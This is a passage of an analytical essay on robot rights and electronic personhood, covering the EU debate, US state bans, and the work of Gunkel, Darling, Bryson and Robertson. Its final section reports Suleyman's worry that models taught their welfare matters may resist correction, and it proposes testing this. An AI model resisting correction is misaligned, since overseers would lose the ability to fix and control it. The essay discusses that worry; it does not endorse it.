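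The resolution asked the European Commission, which alone can propose EU laws, to consider a list of possible solutions, but it could not itself create electronic persons. Extracts in Logikcull's *Robots, Robot Citizens, and the (Potential) Rights of New Tech* show that the list included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a public register that would link each robot to its fund by a number. Electronic personhood came last, as something to consider "in the long run" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". *Tool or Colleague?* quotes a further clause that would possibly extend "electronic personality" to robots that deal independently with third parties, for example by making contracts. Parliament said that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

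Delvaux compared the status to that of a company and said that it was "not for tomorrow". In this report's terms, she was proposing a narrow kind of legal personhood. The robot would owe money and perhaps sign contracts, but it would have no vote or nationality, and granting it the status would not require believing that it could suffer.

### Bryson's objection

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, dismissed Sophia's citizenship as a way of "having a supposed equal you can turn on and off". Her objection to electronic persons concerned money.

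She had made the point about tax in June 2016, when Delvaux's draft had people talking about robots' contributions to social security. Bryson (2016) wrote in *Robots are owned. Owners are taxed*, a post the Aspen Institute reprinted, that people build robots and the ones that affect the economy belong to the rich, so a government that wants a share of the wealth should tax the owners. She added that declaring the robots persons in order to tax them makes no sense. It would put a new taxpayer between the state and the people who have the money.

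With two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, Bryson extended the argument to damages in 2017. They accepted that legislators could make robots legal persons, as they have done with companies, but thought it a bad idea because firms would use robots as liability shields. Suppose a robot does €5 million of damage and its fund holds €1 million. If the robot alone is liable, the victim loses €4 million and the firm that profited from the robot owes nothing more. Their fear was reasonable because Parliament's list included limited liability for makers, owners and users who paid into a fund or took out insurance.

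For accidents, electronic personhood adds something to insurance mainly when it reduces what a human or a company would otherwise pay. Defenders can answer that companies limit liability too, and that legislators could require a fund large enough to cover serious accidents. But such a fund could compensate victims without making the machine a person, as compulsory car insurance already does without making cars persons. The case for some kind of legal status is harder to dismiss for contracts.

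In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter, which others signed later. They called legal personality for robots "inappropriate whatever the legal status model". If lawmakers modelled it on a human being, a robot could claim dignity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with human rights. If they modelled it on a company, people would still have to direct the legal person. The argument about companies is the stronger reply to Delvaux, who had never proposed to treat robots like human beings. The signatories also blamed "sensational press announcements" for distorting public views of what robots can do, very likely with Sophia in mind.

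### How far Robertson's argument reaches

Robertson's question about who belongs has little bearing on a compensation fund. Insuring a robot does not make it a member of a nation, and registering a forklift does not lengthen a Syrian refugee's wait for papers in Germany. Legal writers on electronic personhood seem not to cite her. The closest case is again Fernandes, who cites Robertson's remark that robot rights depend on a country's dominant institutions and are not a subset of human rights, alongside Bryson's work on legal personhood.

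A less prominent part of Robertson's argument does apply. She holds that robots embody the priorities of whoever pays for them, and Bryson similarly suspects that a status letting owners cap their losses would serve the owners first. The word "person" also did the proposal some harm. Jones designed his robot register without it, and if Parliament had spoken only of insurance and registration numbers, the tabloids and the roboticists would probably have taken little notice.

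### The law in 2026

The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. Its expert group on liability concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, and in October 2020 Parliament itself declared that AI systems had none. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that provide or use AI systems.

A new product liability directive, also from 2024, applies more directly to the case of the injured warehouse worker. It counts software as a product, and makers can be liable for defects that arise after sale while the product is still under their control. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. The EU has thus filled much of the gap that worried Delvaux by making it easier to sue companies,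 without creating a new legal person that could shield anyone from liability.

Several American states have gone further and ruled out AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah forbade its public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. Utah's ban also covers land, plants, bodies of water, the weather and astronomical objects, which suggests that legislators were at least as worried about campaigns for the rights of nature as they were about robots.

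A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, which is more plainly about machines, would declare AI systems nonsentient, stop them from owning property and leave responsibility for any harm with humans and companies. It would also bar them from serving as company directors or managers. This ban would block a route to robot citizenship that Goertzel described to Fernandes after talks with the government of Malta. In the first stage, a company with no humans in it would own the robot.

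Like the European debate, these clauses concern liability and control. The Ohio bill would also prohibit an AI system from being anyone's spouse, which is unrelated to liability for accidents. Its sponsors were thinking about who may belong to a household, as were the planners who included a robot housekeeper in the fictional Inobe family, but the sponsors wanted to exclude robots.

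## How David Gunkel and Kate Darling's arguments meet Robertson's

Most philosophers and lawyers who write on robot rights have not drawn on Robertson's work. David Gunkel, a communication scholar at Northern Illinois University, is among the most prolific writers on the subject. His article "The Other Question", which appeared online in 2017, does not list her in its references. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, notes that Gunkel's *Robot Rights* (2018), the first book devoted wholly to the subject, cites her 2014 article where it touches on Asian thought. Gunkel's later *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023) is not known to use her work. The same is true of the 2016 chapter and the 2021 book, *The New Breed*, by Kate Darling, a technologist and legal scholar, and of *Rights for Robots* (2021) by Joshua Gellers, a political scientist who did field research in Japan and interviewed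 roboticists. These works may still contain a stray reference to her.

Harris found that writers on AI rights often seem unaware of one another, so Robertson's case is not unusual. Harris's history cites her article in its introduction, next to a 2010 paper by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, as an example of journal work in the field. She appears in none of the streams of research it traces, from science fiction to social psychology. The history mentions her again only when discussing its limitations, as a Western scholar whose research focuses on Asian religions and philosophies. That description fits her remarks on Shinto, but much of her article is about residence permits rather than an animist case for robots.

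In her notes, Robertson cites Coeckelbergh's paper and objects that people who discuss robot rights outside Japan assume a singular, rational and coherent self, whereas scholars of Japan describe one that is partly porous and depends on its relations with others. Gunkel makes much the same objection in an interview with the Sentience Institute, *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022). He says the literature starts from Descartes's conscious individual, who is alone at first and must then work out what he owes to others. Gunkel had already attacked that picture in *The Machine Question* (2012), before Robertson's article came out, so they probably arrived at the objection separately.

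### Can robots have rights, and should they?

Gunkel separates two questions, following David Hume's warning that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. Can robots have rights? And should they? Devlin (2019), in *Robot Rights, by David J. Gunkel*, sets out the four combinations around which he builds his book. Each has its defenders:

- Robots cannot have rights, so they should not. Gunkel reads the open letter against electronic persons in this spirit, since its signatories regarded robots as tools, however autonomous.
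- Robots can have rights, so they should. The philosopher William Lycan argued in 1985, in a paper mainly about abortion, that artificial humans with as good a claim to be persons as ours would have the same moral rights.
- Robots can have rights, but they should not. Joanna Bryson accepts that legislators could make robots legal persons and thinks that they would be foolish to do it.
- Robots cannot have rights, but they should have them anyway. Gunkel puts Darling here.

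"Can" has two meanings in this scheme, which makes it less tidy than it looks. Gunkel told the Sentience Institute that robots can obviously have rights, because all it takes is a law. That is true of legal rights, but whether a robot can have rights in Lycan's sense depends on what the machine is like. Darling's position would make no sense if "cannot" meant that no legislature could pass such a law, but it is coherent if she means that robots lack moral status and that the law should protect them anyway.

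None of the four positions satisfies Gunkel. He prefers a relational approach, in which moral status arises from how we relate to an entity and not from properties such as consciousness, partly because we can't look inside a machine to check for those properties. When the Google engineer Blake Lemoine decided in 2022 that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient, his only evidence was its conversation. Following the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, Gunkel also argues that we have to respond to others before we have settled what they are. He draws on environmental ethics as well. People have responsibilities towards a mountain even though it feels no pain, and he thinks something similar could hold for artifacts.

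Coeckelbergh had already named the approach in his 2010 paper. In the passage Harris quotes, he proposes relying on a robot's features "as they appear to us", within a particular relation and the social structures around it, instead of seeking certain knowledge of its real features.

### Would robots' rights cost people anything?

Gunkel answers the fear that robots will crowd people out by arguing that a robot's rights need not be human rights. In *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, Gunkel (2020) credits Darling with this point and explains it using the work of Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who a century ago divided rights into claims, powers, privileges and immunities. A legislature can grant one of these without the rest. For example, two French lawyers, Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan, have proposed giving household robots like Alexa a right to privacy, which would protect the family's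 data without requiring that Alexa also be allowed to vote. Gunkel writes that debating robots' rights "does not necessarily take anything away from human beings", a line Devlin quotes with approval.

The word "necessarily" matters, because whether a robot's right takes something from people depends on the particular right. Gunkel also mentions that twelve American states have given delivery robots the rights of pedestrians, to settle who may go first at a crossing. On a narrow pavement, a robot with those rights does take something from a person in a wheelchair coming the other way, even if only half a minute.

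This is a good answer to the claim that honours for machines make it harder for people to win status, and it fits the cases of Paro and Sophia, where nobody seems to have lost a right. But it doesn't address Robertson's other claim, that such grants reveal whom a state treats as belonging. Neither Paro's family register nor Sophia's citizenship seems to have carried any of Hohfeld's four elements. The officials granted membership, or at least the appearance of it. A list of separate entitlements leaves out membership, which is what the Saudi mother wanted for her daughter.

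### Whose feelings count?

Darling would protect social robots because of how people respond to them. She means robots with bodies, such as Paro, that seem to move on their own and behave socially. People treat these robots as alive even though they know they are machines. At a 2013 workshop in Geneva, she gave participants robot dinosaurs to play with and later told them to destroy the toys. They refused. One participant took a hatchet to a dinosaur only after she threatened to have them all destroyed.

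Kate Darling's argument for a law against abusing lifelike robots follows Immanuel Kant's argument about animals. Kant thought that we owe animals nothing directly, but that someone who is cruel to them damages his character and comes to treat people worse. If hurting a lifelike robot has the same effect, a legislature has a reason to forbid it even if the robot feels nothing.

The studies that Harris collects give Darling's argument mixed support. In 2005, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues reran Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim. Participants showed compassion for the robot, but with some urging from the experimenter they all went on to the maximum voltage. In online forums about AIBO, Sony's robot dog, only 12 per cent of members said it had moral standing. So people do feel something for robots, as Darling's argument requires, but the feeling may not be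 strong enough to stop them from hurting one. Her argument also requires that people who hurt robots become crueller to each other, which neither study tests.

In a study of sixty children, participants were more likely to judge an act against an artificial agent morally wrong if the agent expressed harm and claimed rights of its own. A manufacturer can program a robot to do both. If the law followed such reactions, the companies that design robots would help decide which ones the law protected, which is Robertson's point about who pays for robots.

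Gunkel asks Darling whom she includes when she writes about how "we" feel. Robertson can partly answer this for Japan, though she is better on who is left out of the "we" than on how those included feel. Laws respond mainly to people who can vote, and by her figures about 600,000 Zainichi Koreans had not become Japanese citizens in 2014, so they could not vote in national elections. The survey on carers that she cites recorded what elderly Japanese people wanted, but not what Filipino nurses thought of working beside robots. A law based on the public's affection for machines could therefore reflect the feelings of people who have no similar affection for those nurses.

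Gunkel extends the discussion of power with a point from the environmental ethicist Thomas Birch, that when a society widens its moral circle, someone already inside has to decide to let the others in. Mary Wollstonecraft, for example, addressed her case for women's rights to men because men could grant them. Gunkel told the Sentience Institute that the place of robots is therefore "entirely ours to decide", since "we're the insiders". The question he asked Darling could also be asked of him here.

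In Robertson's account of Japan, the insiders who decided who belonged could be very few. In 1952, one ministry decided that Koreans in Japan were no longer Japanese. In Yokohama, kindergarten pupils applied for a residence certificate on behalf of the seal Tama-chan, while foreign residents, who could speak for themselves, put on whiskers to get a hearing. Legal theorists disagree about whether the holder of a right must be able to claim it (the will theory) or need only have an interest that the right would protect (the interest theory). The foreign residents met both conditions but did not get certificates, while Tama-chan, who met at most the second, and the robot Paro, which met neither, did.

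### The seal and the carer

This looks like trouble for the relational approach. Suppose the residents of a nursing home dote on Paro, the robot seal, and avoid the carer from Manila. If moral status depended only on how the residents treated them, the seal would outrank the carer. Anyone who bases status on properties can explain that this is absurd because the carer can suffer and Paro can't.

Gunkel's best reply is that we can have a relationship with someone without liking or accepting them. The carer gets the residents out of bed every morning and talks to them while she does it. She already has a much fuller relationship with them than the seal does, and their coldness is a failure to respond to her, not evidence that there is nothing to respond to. Levinas supports this reply because he holds that another person has a claim on us before we decide whether to accept it. In *The Machine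 Question* Gunkel describes this as "an uncontrolled and incomprehensible exposure to the face of the Other", which no survey of patients' preferences could measure. Coeckelbergh's version is more vulnerable to the objection because it relies on how others appear to us within existing social structures, and those structures make the carer look like an outsider.

Still, to call the residents' coldness a failure, Gunkel needs a way to tell good responses from bad ones. The obvious grounds are that the carer can be hurt and humiliated, and these are properties. He might do better to accept a mixed view, on which anyone who can suffer has a minimum of moral status and relationships can add to it. The carer would then have moral status however the residents treated her, and rivers and perhaps robots could gain it through relationships. But Gunkel would have to give up the idea that relations come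 before everything else, which is the part of his view he cares about most.

I don't think a theory that bases moral status on properties would have helped the people in Robertson's history much, though. The officials who ended Koreans' Japanese nationality in 1952 went by a register, so they did not need to argue that Koreans couldn't suffer.

Robertson's history also bears on Gunkel's suggestion that indigenous ideas of kinship could help people live with machines without treating them as slaves. He warns Western scholars against taking whatever suits them from other cultures. *Social Robots and Society*, a textbook chapter, likewise calls for perspectives from other cultures and points to work on the African philosophy of Ubuntu, which Gunkel also recommends. Robertson's material suggests another reason for care, because the Japanese state also used kinship to exclude people. The family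 register recorded a foreign wife only in a note, even though the same idea of the family could include a robot housekeeper.

### Birhane and van Dijk on human welfare

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, and Jelle van Dijk, a design researcher, share much of Gunkel's philosophy but reach the opposite conclusion. In "Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead" (2020), they reject Descartes's solitary mind, as Gunkel does. They argue that robots, like other artifacts, arise from human life and mediate it, so a robot is not the kind of thing that could have rights. They call the debate a first-world problem and say that biased software, the loss of privacy and the exploited labour behind AI systems are meanwhile harming the least privileged people.

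Their paper is not known to cite Robertson, so they seem to have reached a similar concern independently. Like her, they look past the machine to the people who build it and the people it harms. But they want ethicists to drop robot rights and turn to something more urgent, whereas Robertson treats the talk of robots' rights as evidence. Proposals to grant robots citizenship are one of her ways of finding out whom a state envisions as its citizens.

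The claim that robot rights draw attention away from people is hard to establish. Harris found that publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities had grown exponentially, but there is evidence that academic publishing as a whole grew similarly, so the growth doesn't show that ethicists were neglecting anyone. Most of the newspaper articles on Sophia mentioned Saudi women, which is evidence against the claim for journalists.

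### Models without bodies

The latest dispute over how to treat machines concerns language models. In October 2026, Business Standard's "Can AI 'feel' pain?" reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. The ban is for extreme cases and doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. In December 2026, TechSpot's "Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings" reported that he had since called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models will be very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters.

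Suleyman's objection about control, as TechSpot reports it, is a prediction about what the machine will do. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model, teaching only one that its welfare matters, and checking whether that copy resists correction more. Robertson's argument doesn't depend on how the machine behaves. She can ask why officials honoured Paro although a toy seal will never resist anybody, and could ask the same about a language model that did everything it was told.

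Anthropic's ban is also nearly the reverse of Sophia's citizenship. Saudi Arabia announced a legal status for a machine that hardly anyone believed could feel, whereas Anthropic offers its models some protection in case they can feel, without making them legal persons. In Hohfeld's terms, the models get no legal claim of their own, because the company makes the rule and enforces it against its users.

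Birch's point about power applies easily to this case, with a company in place of a ministry, and so does Robertson's point that machines embody the priorities of whoever pays for them. Her comparison of who gets recognition first would also apply, if someone investigated whether the people who label data for language models, or screen violent text for them, are as explicitly protected against abuse as the models are. The workers' contracts would provide part of the answer.

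Robertson's account of the household is harder to apply to AI that runs in the cloud. She writes about robots with faces, genders and chores, which planners could picture living with the Inobes. Gunkel insists that AI in the cloud also has a body, made of servers and cables, and he is right that this matters for the climate, but people are unlikely to accept a data centre as a member of the family. He thinks a company may be a better model than an animal for an AI system spread over many places, and a company can be a legal person without joining a family. The Tokyo ward of Shibuya did make a resident of a chatbot that had no body, but the chatbot was presented as a seven-year-old boy, so it still had a sex and an age.
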